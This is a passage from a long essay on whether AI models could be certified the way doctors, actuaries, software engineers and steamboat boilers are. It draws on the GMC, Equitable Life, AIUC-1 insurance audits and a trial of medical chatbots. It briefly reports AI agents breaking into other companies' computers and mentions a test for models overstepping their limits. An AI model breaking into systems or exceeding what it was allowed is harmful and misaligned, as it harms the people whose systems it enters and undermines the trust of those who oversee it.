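The assumption would have been more accurate in the sixteenth century. Henry VIII founded the College in 1518 at the urging of six leading medical men, including his own physician, Thomas Linacre. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *History*, the charter allowed the six to license qualified practitioners and prosecute malpractice.

By the middle of the nineteenth century the College was one of 19 bodies that regulated the medical profession, each with its own test of competence, according to the General Medical Council's *Our history*. A doctor from Glasgow might not be able to practise elsewhere, and estimates from the 1841 census suggest that a third of doctors in England had no qualification. With many examiners and no common standard, patients were in roughly the same position as someone buying an AI model today.

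The Medical Act 1858 created the General Medical Council (GMC) and a single register of doctors. Thousands of doctors applied in the last days of that year, which delayed the register's first edition by six months. In 1860 the council removed its first doctor, Richard Organ, for being unqualified. The founders wanted patients to be able to tell qualified practitioners from unqualified ones, which in Friedman's terms is certification. The present system goes further by also requiring doctors who treat patients to hold a licence from the GMC.

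### How the two bodies divide the work

A doctor who wants to specialise in internal medicine in Britain must first pass the membership examination that the College runs with its two sister colleges. It has two written papers and a clinical examination. According to the Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians' *Part 1 and Part 2 written examinations*, the GMC approves the examination, so the GMC's relation to the colleges is close to accreditation.

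Since 2012 the General Medical Council (GMC) has used revalidation throughout doctors' careers to address the weakness that Arrow's colleague saw in medical licences. In the process described in the GMC's *What is revalidation?*, doctors collect feedback from patients and colleagues, along with any complaints, and discuss it every year with a trained appraiser. Every five years a senior doctor, the responsible officer, tells the GMC whether the doctor is keeping up to date and giving good care. The GMC then decides whether the doctor keeps the licence.

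Between revalidations, anyone can raise a concern about a doctor's fitness to practise. The General Medical Council's *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026) sets out the stages. Staff first decide whether the concern is serious enough to investigate. After an investigation, two case examiners, one a doctor and one not, can close the case, issue a warning, agree restrictions or send it to a tribunal. The tribunals operate separately from the GMC's investigators, and both the doctor and the GMC can appeal to the courts.

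Few concerns about doctors reach a tribunal. In 2025 the General Medical Council assessed 13,465 concerns and closed 90 percent of them at the first stage, according to its *GMC publishes fitness to practise data for doctors*. Tribunals heard 160 cases, suspended 68 doctors and struck off 48, or about one in 8,500 of the 410,566 registered doctors. More than 90 percent of tribunal cases involved misconduct, a criminal conviction or both. The threat of losing a licence is therefore mainly a check on how doctors behave, and the system relies on examinations and revalidation to catch ordinary gaps in knowledge.

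Both investigators and tribunals can be too lenient. Around 2000, critics faulted the GMC for striking off too few doctors, after serious failings at Bristol Royal Infirmary and the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered his patients. Until then the profession had largely regulated itself. Eighteen of the GMC's original 24 council members came from the royal colleges and universities, the kind of professional control Friedman criticised. After public inquiries into the two cases, the Privy Council, a body that advises the monarch, began appointing the medical members, who had previously been elected. Half of the 12 council members are now lay people.

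BBC News' *Doctor sexual misconduct hearings too lenient, review suggests* reports on a review of 46 sexual misconduct cases that judged the sanctions too lenient in about a quarter of them. Some tribunals had suspended doctors whom the GMC wanted struck off. The Professional Standards Authority's *General Medical Council Performance Review*, part of its yearly reporting to Parliament, found that the GMC met all 18 of the authority's standards in 2024/25. A regulator can evidently meet its overseer's standards while individual decisions remain open to serious criticism.

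The UK government has consulted on a draft order that would repeal most of the Medical Act 1983, which gives the GMC its powers. The consultation ended in July 2026.

### What registration does not cover

Registration certifies a person's competence and conduct, not any particular treatment or research claim. If a cardiologist publishes a study claiming that a new drug halves the risk of a heart attack, a reader can check that she is qualified and still on the register, but needs the trial data and the judgment of a drug regulator to find out whether the drug works.

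The College's 2024 dispute over physician associates is an example of the difference. These health workers are not doctors but treat patients under a senior doctor's supervision. The National Health Service planned to increase their number from about 3,200 in 2022 to 10,000 by 2036/37. Some of the College's fellows called for an extraordinary general meeting, one of only three in its history, over concerns that included patient safety. The College was not neutral, because it had hosted the associates' own faculty since 2015.

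Before the meeting, the College surveyed 12,053 of its doctor members, of whom 17.7 percent replied. The deputy registrar presented the results in a ten-minute slot on 13 March 2024, and members complained that the slides made opinion look more favourable to associates than it was. The College then commissioned an independent review from The King's Fund, a health charity. Buckingham and Perera (2024), in *Royal College of Physicians*, checked the raw data and confirmed the complaint.

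Each question had a scale from 1 to 5, with labels only at the two ends. The College had grouped the middle answer with the positive ones. If 40 doctors out of 100 chose 1 or 2, 25 chose 3, and 35 chose 4 or 5, more would be against than in favour, but the College's method would count 60 percent as positive. The slides also left out unfavourable headline results, such as the finding that 41 percent did not support having associates in their teams. They also excluded the 46 percent of respondents who had worked with associates in the past. College staff had assumed, without checking, that this share was too high to be representative.

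Buckingham and Perera could reproduce every figure on the slides from the data, and each was technically accurate. But they judged parts of the analysis misleading and found no systematic quality checks. Five days after the meeting, the College released survey data with an apology from its president. The registrar and deputy registrar resigned soon afterwards, and the president stepped aside in June. The College accepted the review in full.

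The physicians involved were senior members of a profession with strict entry rules, but that did not make their survey analysis sound. Outsiders settled the matter because they had access to the complete results. An AI company can mislead in the same way, by publishing accurate scores and omitting the unfavourable ones. Licensing its researchers would not by itself give anyone else the missing scores.

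### Could AI developers form a similar profession?

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI development with medicine. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled the classic principles of medical ethics. He argued that principles work in medicine because of four supports that AI development lacks. He was writing about ethics in general, but the same supports help explain why patients can rely on what a physician tells them.

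One difference between medicine and AI development is that physicians share an aim, promoting the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. Employees of AI companies owe such duties mainly to shareholders, and the people a system affects may not even be its customers. Mittelstadt anticipated the objection that hospitals also face commercial pressure, and answered that strict regulation keeps them from sacrificing patients to profit. That is a fair answer, but it credits the regulation more than the shared aim. British doctors had the same aim when they regulated themselves, and it took two public inquiries to reform the system.

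Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association wrote its first code of ethics in 1847, and later rules often followed disasters, as the Nuremberg Code on human experiments followed the atrocities of Nazi doctors. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition. This difference could shrink as failures accumulate. For example, OpenAI developed its test of overstepping in response to a failure, although a test that one company adopts for itself is not yet a professional norm.

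Mittelstadt's third point was that medicine has proven ways to turn principles into practice, such as ethics committees and precedents from earlier cases, while AI developers who promise "fairness" have to choose among several incompatible meanings of the word. This argument is weaker for capability claims, because a rule that a company must publish all its test results needs much less interpretation than a rule that it must be fair. The IDx-DR trial also turned a claim about eye screening into numerical thresholds. The argument is strong again when a claim is as broad as saying that an AI works like a sharp lawyer.

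The last support is legal and professional accountability, and Mittelstadt's evidence suggests that principles do little without it. He cites a meta-analysis in which codes of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise, while the main computing associations can only expel a member, who may carry on working. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that without a defined profession there is nobody on whom to impose standards. That goes too far, since a government can impose them on companies.

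Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with those who build facial recognition for the police. He found it odd that society licenses professionals but not the people who build systems to replace them. But he also warned that focusing on unethical individuals distracts from unethical companies, and that a fault in an AI system can rarely be traced to one person. Both warnings count against his proposal. Removing an engineer from the register would do little if her employer had decided which scores to publish.

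A more basic reply is that AI researchers resemble medical scientists more than clinicians. A biochemist who develops a drug does not need a medical licence. Even a qualified doctor may not need one for work away from patients, such as purely medico-legal work, according to the MDU, which advises doctors on legal matters. Society controls medical science mainly by checking the research and the resulting product. If the analogy holds, a model needs something like a drug trial, and the people who train or test it do not need a licence.

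The analogy works well for research. It fits less well once a company offers the model to the public, because patients usually get a new prescription drug through a licensed clinician, while a chatbot can give advice without one. If its maker calls it a wellness aid, the chatbot may also avoid product review.

### When a model passes the examination

A simpler idea would be to give models the examination that doctors take. Models have already passed the American medical licensing examination and a bar examination, but Pasfield (2025), in *Powering LLM Regulation through Data*, had not seen anyone argue that passing such an examination should certify a model.

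An examination tests only a small part of a physician's work, and examiners infer the rest. They can largely assume that a person who can name the treatment for a bleed on the brain can also hold a conversation, notice that a patient is confused and ask about what the patient left out. Supervised training should expose many of the exceptions. A model may have the knowledge without these other abilities, or its training data may have included the questions. An examination with good construct validity for people can therefore have poor construct validity for models.

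Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured how large the gap can be in a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. The researchers first tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R alone on these scenarios. They then asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong and what to do next. Some used a model, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a web search. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the results.

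| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. Without a human user, the models nearly always recognised the condition but chose the right action only a little more than half the time, so testing only diagnosis would have overstated their usefulness even then.

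In about 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, users often gave incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Two users described the same symptoms of a bleed on the brain. The one who reported the "worst headache ever" got advice from the model to go to hospital, while the one who reported a "terrible" headache got advice to lie down in a dark room.

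According to CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, about half of the mistakes appeared to result from user error. This only partly excuses the models, because patients also give doctors incomplete accounts, and part of a doctor's skill is asking the right questions.

Ethan Goh of Stanford pointed out that the trial's participants were asking about invented illnesses, and people may describe their own symptoms differently. The three models date from 2024, and OpenAI has retired the one it supplied. The company says its newer models are significantly better at health questions, but it cited internal data. The trial's percentages are therefore not estimates for the models of late 2026. But the comparison is useful because it separates a model's medical knowledge from what people can get out of it. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, argues in the University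 of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users, much as medicines need clinical trials. His team plans a similar study in other countries and languages.

A newer experiment, *MentalHospital* (2026), tested the clinician's side of the conversation by putting 12 models, 14 medical trainees and 8 human experts through simulated psychiatric consultations. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 percentage points, and the experts beat it by 37. Experts also scored higher than the best model for professional interviewing (4.25 against 3.72). But the best models scored higher than the experts for expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22) and appropriateness of treatment (3.48 against 2.96). A single pass mark would hide these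 differences, which a hospital would need to know before deciding which tasks to give a model.

Pasfield proposes instead to certify each use of a model separately. Experts would write typical requests and good answers, agree on a pass mark, and keep part of the test secret so that developers could not train on it. Like a human therapist, a company with an AI mental health coach would then have a recognised way to show that the coach works. The Oxford results suggest that some of the test requests should come from patients, because an expert who writes a question about a bleed on the brain is likely to include the symptoms that matter, while a frightened patient may mention only a terrible headache.

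## Actuaries: signing an opinion about an uncertain future

An actuary vouches for an estimate of losses that have not happened yet, whereas an FDA reviewer reads the results of finished trials and a medical examiner marks answers that a candidate has already given. Actuaries work out how much money an insurer or pension fund must hold today to pay claims and pensions later, sometimes decades later, and some of them must sign their names to the answer. Sir Derek Morris (2005) wrote in the *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession* that actuaries, in nearly all their work, seek to measure and analyse an uncertain future. No established profession comes closer to the task of estimating how much damage an AI model might do.

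### From examination to signature

An American actuary starts by passing a series of examinations set by a professional society, but must meet further requirements to sign an opinion. *Is Your Actuary Qualified?*, a guide from the consultancy Sigma Actuary, quotes the basic ones: membership of a recognised actuarial body, three years of responsible experience, and knowledge of the law that applies to the opinion.

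The actuary's signature matters because regulators ask for it. American insurers of cars, buildings and liability file an annual statement under instructions from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), an organization of state insurance regulators. The filing includes an actuary's signed opinion on the insurer's reserves, the amounts recorded in its accounts for claims it still has to pay. The American Academy of Actuaries' practice note for signers, *Statements of Actuarial Opinion on P/C Loss Reserves (2025)*, also covers two companion documents, a summary and a full actuarial report.

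In Britain in 2005, regulators reserved certain roles in life insurance and pensions for actuaries. A pension scheme's Scheme Actuary, for instance, advised the trustees on what the scheme owed and how much to pay in. People in these roles also had to report some kinds of problem to the regulator. About three-quarters of actuaries held no reserved role, and insurers of cars and houses did not need an actuary, partly because their claims usually settle sooner. Morris recommended keeping the reserved roles in life insurance and pensions for the time being, but added that actuaries had no claim to a permanent monopoly if other people could acquire the skills.

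Written standards then limit how the actuary reaches an opinion. For American reserves, the main one is the Actuarial Standards Board's *Statements of Actuarial Opinion Regarding Property/Casualty Loss, Loss Adjustment Expense* (2024), which applies to opinions issued since 1 October 2024. Under it, the actuary should identify the opinion's intended users and purpose. An actuary who relies on someone else's model should follow a separate standard on modelling. If the methods or assumptions differ from those behind the previous year's opinion, the actuary should determine whether the change is likely to affect the estimate materially. A similar rule for AI benchmarks would require a company that changed its harness to work out how much of a higher score came from the change.

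The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline investigates complaints about American actuaries and can recommend a penalty to the actuary's professional body. An actuary who is expelled can lose the right to sign opinions, because that right depends on membership. British actuaries ran their own disciplinary scheme until Morris recommended outside oversight.

### Five possible opinions

Suppose an insurer has so far paid $72 million for last year's car accidents. In earlier years it had usually paid about 40 percent of the eventual total by this stage. If the same share holds, the total will be $180 million, and $108 million remains to be paid. But the share has varied between 36 and 45 percent. At 45 percent the insurer still owes $88 million, and at 36 percent it owes $128 million.

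A real actuary would compare several methods, and the range of estimates she considers reasonable is usually narrower than the range of possible outcomes. For simplicity, suppose her reasonable range is $88 million to $128 million. Under the standard, she can then give one of five types of opinion.

| What the actuary finds | Type of opinion | What she adds |
|---|---|---|
| The reserve is $110 million | Reasonable | |
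| The reserve is $80 million | Deficient or inadequate | The lowest reasonable amount, $88 million |
| The reserve is $140 million | Redundant or excessive | The highest reasonable amount, $128 million |
| The reserve is $110 million, but she cannot estimate one large group of injury claims | Qualified | A judgment on the reserve without those claims |
| The claims records are too poor to support a conclusion | No opinion | The reasons |

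An actuary would call a reserve of $88 million "reasonable", and would say the same of one of $128 million, although they are $40 million apart. A reserve of $110 million could therefore turn out $18 million too low without the actuary having made a mistake. If the insurer had only $15 million of spare capital, that shortfall would ruin it. For this reason, the NAIC requires the actuary to comment in every opinion on the risk of "material adverse deviation", which is the risk that claims exceed the reserve by enough to matter.

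### Equitable Life

The British system failed badly at Equitable Life, the world's oldest mutual life insurer, which was owned by its policyholders. From the 1950s until 1988 it sold pension policies with a guaranteed annuity rate, a minimum yearly income for each pound of savings at retirement. For most of that time the guarantee cost nothing, because current annuity rates were higher. Then interest rates fell, and by 1998 the guaranteed rates in policies sold from 1975 onwards were about 25 percent above current ones.

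Equitable limited the cost by adjusting the final bonus, a part of each pension fund that it had not guaranteed. Penrose, in *Annuity Guarantees and the Hyman Case*, the opening chapter of the official inquiry into the company, reproduces an example that its appointed actuary, Christopher Headdon, sent to directors in September 1998. A policyholder retires with £100,000, of which £80,000 is guaranteed benefits and £20,000 is final bonus. His policy guarantees an annuity rate of 10 percent, and the current rate is 9 percent. If he insisted on the guaranteed rate, Equitable would cut his final bonus to £10,000 and pay him 10 percent of £90,000. He would receive £9,000 a year, the same as without a guarantee, instead of the £10,000 he might have expected. The guarantee would be worth something to him only if the current rate fell below 8 percent.

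That month Headdon told directors that applying the guaranteed rates to the whole of each fund could cost up to about £1.5 billion. He expected to set aside only about £100 million, because even the existing bonus policy would cost something if interest rates stayed low. That would be enough only if the bonus policy was legal. Executives thought paying in full was untenable, partly because it would be unfair to other policyholders and partly because it would damage Equitable's solvency. The MP Vince Cable later said in a parliamentary debate that Equitable had at first set aside only £50 million (Hansard, 2002).

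Andrew Soundy, one of the company's actuaries, had warned in 1993 that people might think the approach underhand, but he failed to persuade two more senior actuaries, one of whom was Headdon.

On 20 July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that Equitable's directors could not pay a smaller final bonus to people who chose the guaranteed rate, according to the Law Gazette's note on the case. Equitable put itself up for sale, found no buyer, and announced on 8 December 2000 that it was closing to new business, as the official notes to the *Equitable Life (Payments) Act 2010* record. It cut the value of its policies in July 2001.

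The government then asked Lord Penrose, a Scottish judge, to investigate. It published his *Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry* (Penrose, 2004) on 8 March 2004, and the minister Ruth Kelly summarised his findings in Parliament the same day (Hansard, 2004). Penrose found that Equitable had for years awarded bonuses that its assets could not support. By the end of 2000, policyholders who had already left had taken £1.8 billion more than their fair share. He did not think the court ruling alone explained the collapse, because claims of £1.5 billion should not have brought down a company with funds of £32 billion.

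Headdon rejected this account, calling the report unbalanced and blaming the ruling, according to *Former Equitable chief hits out at Penrose conclusions*. The ruling did set off the crisis, but the liability it created was less than 5 percent of the funds. Penrose's account of the earlier bonuses better explains why such a small liability was fatal.

Roy Ranson had been Equitable's appointed actuary since 1982, and from 1991 to 1997 he was also chief executive. He was therefore calculating what the company owed while running it, and the company looked healthier when that figure was low. The non-executive directors depended on him for actuarial advice and, in Penrose's view, could hardly influence the decisions that followed from it. The company's auditors did not examine the appointed actuary's calculations, and no other actuary had to review them. For a time, a professional conduct standard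 barred actuaries from criticising fellow appointed actuaries.

Equitable had bought reinsurance (insurance for an insurer), which made its position look safer. The regulator did not see a side letter in which Headdon recorded that the contract would end if claims passed £100 million. Penrose concluded that the regulator would have given Equitable less credit for the contract if it had seen the letter. He did not rule on the letter's purpose, and left questions of legal fault to the courts.

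### Why an outside body took over the technical standards

Kelly used the same statement to announce the Morris review, which reported in March 2005. Morris had no reason to doubt that the great majority of actuaries were skilled and honest, but he found that self-regulation had not protected the public. The profession's standards were weak, ambiguous or too narrow, and outsiders suspected that commercial interests had influenced them. Penrose had already criticised the profession for writing its guidance by consensus, which produced rules that almost any member could accept. No one routinely checked whether actuaries followed the rules.

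Customers could not make up for these weaknesses. Many told Morris that, much like Arrow's patients, they trusted the advice they received without scrutinising it. Customers also put fewer than 10 percent of contracts out to tender in any year. Morris wanted more training for company directors and pension trustees, and Daykin (2005), in *The Morris Review of the United Kingdom's Actuarial Profession*, describes plans for case studies to help trustees recognise conflicts of interest. Training can help people ask better questions, but few trustees will ever be able to redo a valuation.

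Morris thought self-regulation was unlikely to restore public confidence. A dedicated government regulator seemed too expensive for about 4,500 practising actuaries, and dividing the job between existing regulators could have produced different rules for insurance and pensions. He therefore chose independent oversight by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which already supervised the regulation of accountants. A new board within the FRC would write the technical standards. According to an outline from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the profession remained responsible, under supervision, for ethical standards, examinations, compliance checks and discipline.

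It makes sense to treat technical standards differently from the rest because they help determine how large a liability appears in a company's accounts, so the companies that employ and pay actuaries have a direct interest in lenient ones. Under the new system, the profession still supplied expertise but no longer made the final decisions. Outside supervision began in April 2006, according to the Professional Oversight Board's *The Actuarial Profession's progress in implementing the recommendations made to it* (2006).

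Morris also described a problem that is harder to solve by moving a committee. Clients wanted certainty from actuaries, and actuaries often appeared to provide it. Critics blamed them for failing to foresee how far inflation and interest rates would fall in the 1990s. But Morris pointed out that an actuary who insisted on that forecast at the start of the decade would have lost a lot of credibility. Forecasters of AI risk have the same difficulty. If they had a profession, other members might punish them for an unusual forecast years before anyone could know whether it was right.

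### What an opinion on an AI model would need

The actuarial opinion on car insurance depends on records of comparable losses, agreed methods, a stable exposure and a signatory with something to lose. These four conditions exist for AI to very different degrees.

A car insurer can learn from thousands of past claims. Companies that use AI to answer customers can collect similar records, because wrong refunds and leaked addresses are fairly common and have a price. Insurers have few or no past cases of the harms that most concern governments, such as an AI system disabling a power grid. The attack on Hugging Face is useful evidence that agents can break into other companies' computers, but a single attack gives little basis for estimating how often they will do so or how much damage the next one will cause.

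AI evaluation methods are also less settled than actuarial ones. Actuaries have a standard for estimating unpaid claims and can disagree within a range their colleagues recognise. AI evaluators have no comparable standard for turning a test result into an expected loss, and the test results often have wide error ranges.

Exposure means what the insurer has promised to cover. This year's drivers are much like last year's, which is why the 40 percent in the example is informative. A new AI model may replace the old one within months, and customers will give it harder work if it is more capable. A record of few losses could therefore partly reflect the easy tasks customers gave the old model. Even a fixed promise can change in value. Equitable's old policies had the same terms in 1998 as in 1980, but lower interest rates had made them far more expensive to honor.

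A person could sign an opinion on an AI model tomorrow, but there is no professional body that would judge the opinion against a standard and could bar the signer from issuing another. The Equitable case shows that a qualified signatory is not enough when that person also runs the company.

An actuary who applied the American standard to an AI customer service agent with two years of records might manage an opinion, probably with a wide range. For extreme harms from a frontier model, an honest actuary would choose the last row of the table, giving no opinion and explaining why. That statement would still help a government deciding whether to allow a release, because the government would know that the absence of a warning did not mean the risk was small.

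### Insurers as certifiers

Insurance is another route to certification. An insurer that pays for a product's failures has a reason to examine the product first and charge more for a dangerous one. If it cannot estimate the risk, it can refuse cover, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary liability policies. An exclusion resembles an actuary's refusal to give an opinion, although the insurer does not have to explain its decision.

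The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying to combine insurance with certification. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, systems that take actions as well as produce text. Most public descriptions of the standard come from companies that sell the service. Schellman (2026), announcing that it had become the first authorised auditor, says the standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. AIUC tests an agent on thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents and repeats the tests every quarter. Sensiba (2026), another auditor, says the outside firm reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs before AIUC issues a certificate. The certificate covers an individual agent or system of agents, whereas the international standard ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI.

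Customers are starting to see the certificates. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, advertises that it has one. In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that works with AIUC, announced that certified companies could display a mark in its public registry.

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Their offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination in which accountants report on a service company's controls, such as who can see customers' data. The partners, who are selling the offering, describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update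 of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

The accountants bring an existing profession and its rules to this work. But AIUC launched the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. Zeltser, who writes about cybersecurity, points out that AIUC-1 therefore rests on AIUC's own authority, while separate bodies accredit the firms that certify against ISO 42001. AIUC has a reason to be lenient because it sells certificates, but it also has a reason to be strict because it sells insurance. Which reason is stronger depends partly on how much of an insurance claim AIUC would have to pay itself.

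Schellman profits from these audits, but its chief executive warns in *Schellman CEO* (Desai 2026) that customers may mistake a narrow finding for a broad endorsement if an assessment leaves out major risks.

### Pricing failures and confirming capabilities

Insurance works best for frequent, moderate and separate losses. If a customer service agent handles 100,000 conversations a month, and one in 10,000 leads to a $500 loss, the insurer can expect to pay about $5,000 a month. It can set a premium a little above that and adjust it as claims arrive, without understanding why the agent makes mistakes.

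The calculation is harder when many customers depend on one model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of a claim in a given year. If their failures are independent, the insurer will receive about 100 claims a year and can plan for them. If all the failures come from a single flaw in a shared model, the average is still 100, but the insurer will receive no claims in most years and 10,000 in a bad one. Equitable had this problem because falling interest rates made its guarantees more expensive all at once.

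An insurer also cannot lose more than it has. An insurer with $1 billion to pay claims goes bankrupt in a $2 billion disaster and in a $200 billion one, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one. A certificate backed by insurance is therefore weakest for claims that an AI system won't cause the most extreme disasters, unless a government requires more capital or sets the test itself.

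Many capability claims never reach an insurer. If OpenAI's GDPval score were ten points too high, investors and competitors might draw the wrong conclusions, but no policyholder would have a loss to claim for. A law firm could insure itself against errors in Astra's memoranda, and after several years the premium would reflect how much those errors cost. But a low premium would not confirm Grupen's claim that Astra approaches legal work like a sharp lawyer, because the firm might have given Astra only simple contracts.

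## Why AI research has no professional body: the precedent of software engineering

No professional body can end an AI researcher's career, as one can a physician's or an actuary's. The same is true for most software developers, whose field AI grew out of. Software developers came close to forming a licensed profession around 2000, but the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists and practitioners, decided against it.

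### Texas offers a licence

Since 1937 Texas had allowed only licensed professional engineers to use "engineer" as a professional title. Programmers called themselves software engineers anyway, and in June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers voted to recognise software engineering as a discipline. Speed (1999), a former executive director of the board, explains in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* that the board wanted to make licensing simpler for a growing field. No software examination existed yet, so applicants needed 16 years of experience, or 12 with an accredited engineering degree. They also needed nine references, five from licensed engineers.

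Most programmers did not need the new licence, because an "industrial exemption" covered people who worked only on their employer's own products or facilities, as long as they did not use the title outside the company. Speed advised them to practise "title abstinence". A member of the board's advisory committee wrote in Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, that the board's website listed 44 licensed software engineers in May 2002.

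The Texas board had asked the ACM and the Computer Society of the IEEE, an engineers' association, to help define what a licensing examination should test. According to the ACM's own account in Communications of the ACM, its council declared licensing "premature" in May 1999 and unlikely to solve the problems of software quality. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from a joint committee with the Computer Society because the committee had become too closely associated with licensing.

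The council gave two main reasons. The only legal way to get a licence was to pass the general engineering examinations, which covered subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics that few programmers need. The public would also take a licence as an assurance that its holder could produce reliable software, and the council thought the field knew too little to give that assurance. Communications of the ACM's *Not Now, Not Like This* reports that when an ACM panel asked the Texas board why it wanted to license software engineers, the board said it wanted to assure public safety. The panel agreed that no available test could assure this, since programs had nothing like a building code. Some panellists still wanted to take part, because they thought licensing was inevitable or hoped it would help the field mature.

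John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who led a later ACM task force, added practical objections in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, published in *Communications of the ACM*. The industrial exemption would excuse virtually everyone who wrote safety-critical software from licensing. Examiners typically took three years to update a test, and after legal challenges from failed candidates they used only multiple-choice questions, which are poorly suited to this kind of engineering.

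Programmers also had selfish reasons to object. American courts had refused to hear malpractice suits against them, partly because they did not belong to a licensed profession. Computing educators worried in Communications of the ACM that licensing could stop leading researchers from working as consultants. Friedman expected trades to lobby for their own licensing, but here the pressure came from the older engineering profession, and some ACM council members suspected that engineers wanted the fees. The examination later showed that the objection about the exemption was sound, whatever the motives behind it.

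### Eighty-one candidates

Texas and several engineering societies continued without the ACM, and a software engineering examination opened in 2013. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which ran it, reported that 81 candidates took it over five sittings. Only 19 registered for April 2018. NCEES ended the examination after April 2019.

*NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (National Society of Professional Engineers, 2018) reports that the software engineering exam had 15 first-time candidates in April 2017, while the chemical engineering exam had 317. Tim Miller of NCEES said it was hard to attract candidates if state boards did not regulate the work. IEEE-USA pointed to another obstacle, the general engineering exam that candidates had to pass first. Software engineers who were prepared for the general exam could take an existing computer engineering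 exam instead of the software engineering one.

### Nothing to attach a licence to

The software examination supports one common explanation for why AI research has no professional body, which is that none of the work requires a licence. Anyone may train a model, test it and publish the score. Licensing rates in other branches of engineering fit this explanation. In 2001 about 40 percent of American civil engineers held a licence, compared with 10 percent of electrical engineers. Civil engineers often design roads and buildings, and state agencies require a licensed engineer to authorise such designs. In Britain, software engineers had been able to become chartered for almost a decade by 1999, but Trevor Burridge, a consultant writing alongside Speed, found that few did because employers did not ask for it.

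The lack of a reserved activity, meaning work that only licensed people may do, explains why AI researchers have no licensed profession, but not why nobody certifies their models. The FDA does not need a reserved activity because it approves the product. A professional title can also attract applicants without a reserved activity if customers look for the title, as when doctors rushed to join the medical register of 1858 although the law still let unqualified people treat patients.

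A legislature could reserve some AI work for licensed people, but it would have to define that work. Speed thought financial software usually fell outside the Texas law, but the board's working definition listed financial systems as an example of software engineering. Knight and Leveson asked whether using a spreadsheet counted as practising software engineering. It would be easier to reserve a narrow act, such as signing a public report of a model's test results, much as the law reserves certain signatures for actuaries.

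### Inspecting boilers before anyone understood explosions

The ACM objected to licensing software engineers mainly because too little was known in their field, and that objection also applies to AI. But Parliament created the medical register before medical knowledge was settled. Joseph Lister had not yet introduced antiseptic surgery, and doctors could cure few of the diseases they treated.

Steamboat boilers are a closer parallel to AI models because inspectors certified a machine. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. After about 60 people died on the *Helen McGregor* in 1830, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water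 in a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. But few people on the rivers read the report, and confusion about the causes continued for years.

The U.S. Congress passed its first steamboat inspection law in 1838, after an explosion on the *Moselle* killed 151 people. The law was weak, and in 1852 Congress replaced it with a strict one, under which a passenger steamer could not get its papers until two inspectors, one for the hull and one for the boilers, had approved it. Every year the boiler inspector tested high-pressure boilers by filling them with water at one and a half times their permitted working pressure. A standard new boiler, 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch iron, had to hold 165 pounds per square inch before it could work at 110. The inspectors signed a detailed certificate or gave written reasons for refusing one. They could also put a safety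 valve beyond the crew's control.

The act required boats to keep supplying water to their boilers even when standing still, which addressed a major cause of explosions. Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pumps that fed older boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did, so the water level fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Rivermen knew that low water was dangerous but not why, and lawmakers could base a rule on that knowledge before the theory was complete.

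Explosions on the western rivers averaged 8.2 per billion person-miles in the five years to 1852 and 2.4 in the next five, calculated from data given by Langlois and colleagues. They credit the 1852 law with a dramatic initial effect, but find none for the 1838 law. The rate had already fallen by more than 80 percent since the late 1820s, as craftsmen improved the machinery. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federally funded research may have done more for safety than the inspections.

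Incomplete knowledge therefore does not by itself rule out certification. But boiler inspectors had an advantage over AI examiners because their test measured strength directly. A boiler that held 165 pounds of water pressure was strong enough for 110 pounds of steam, at least on that day. Few AI benchmarks measure the ability they are named after so directly.

### What benchmarks measure

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how the designers of language-model benchmarks justify their tests. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences for key words, which left 2,189. A language model cut these to 522, which 29 experts reviewed by hand. The experts kept 445 and recorded how each article defined the ability it tested, chose its questions and scored the answers.

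| What the article did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
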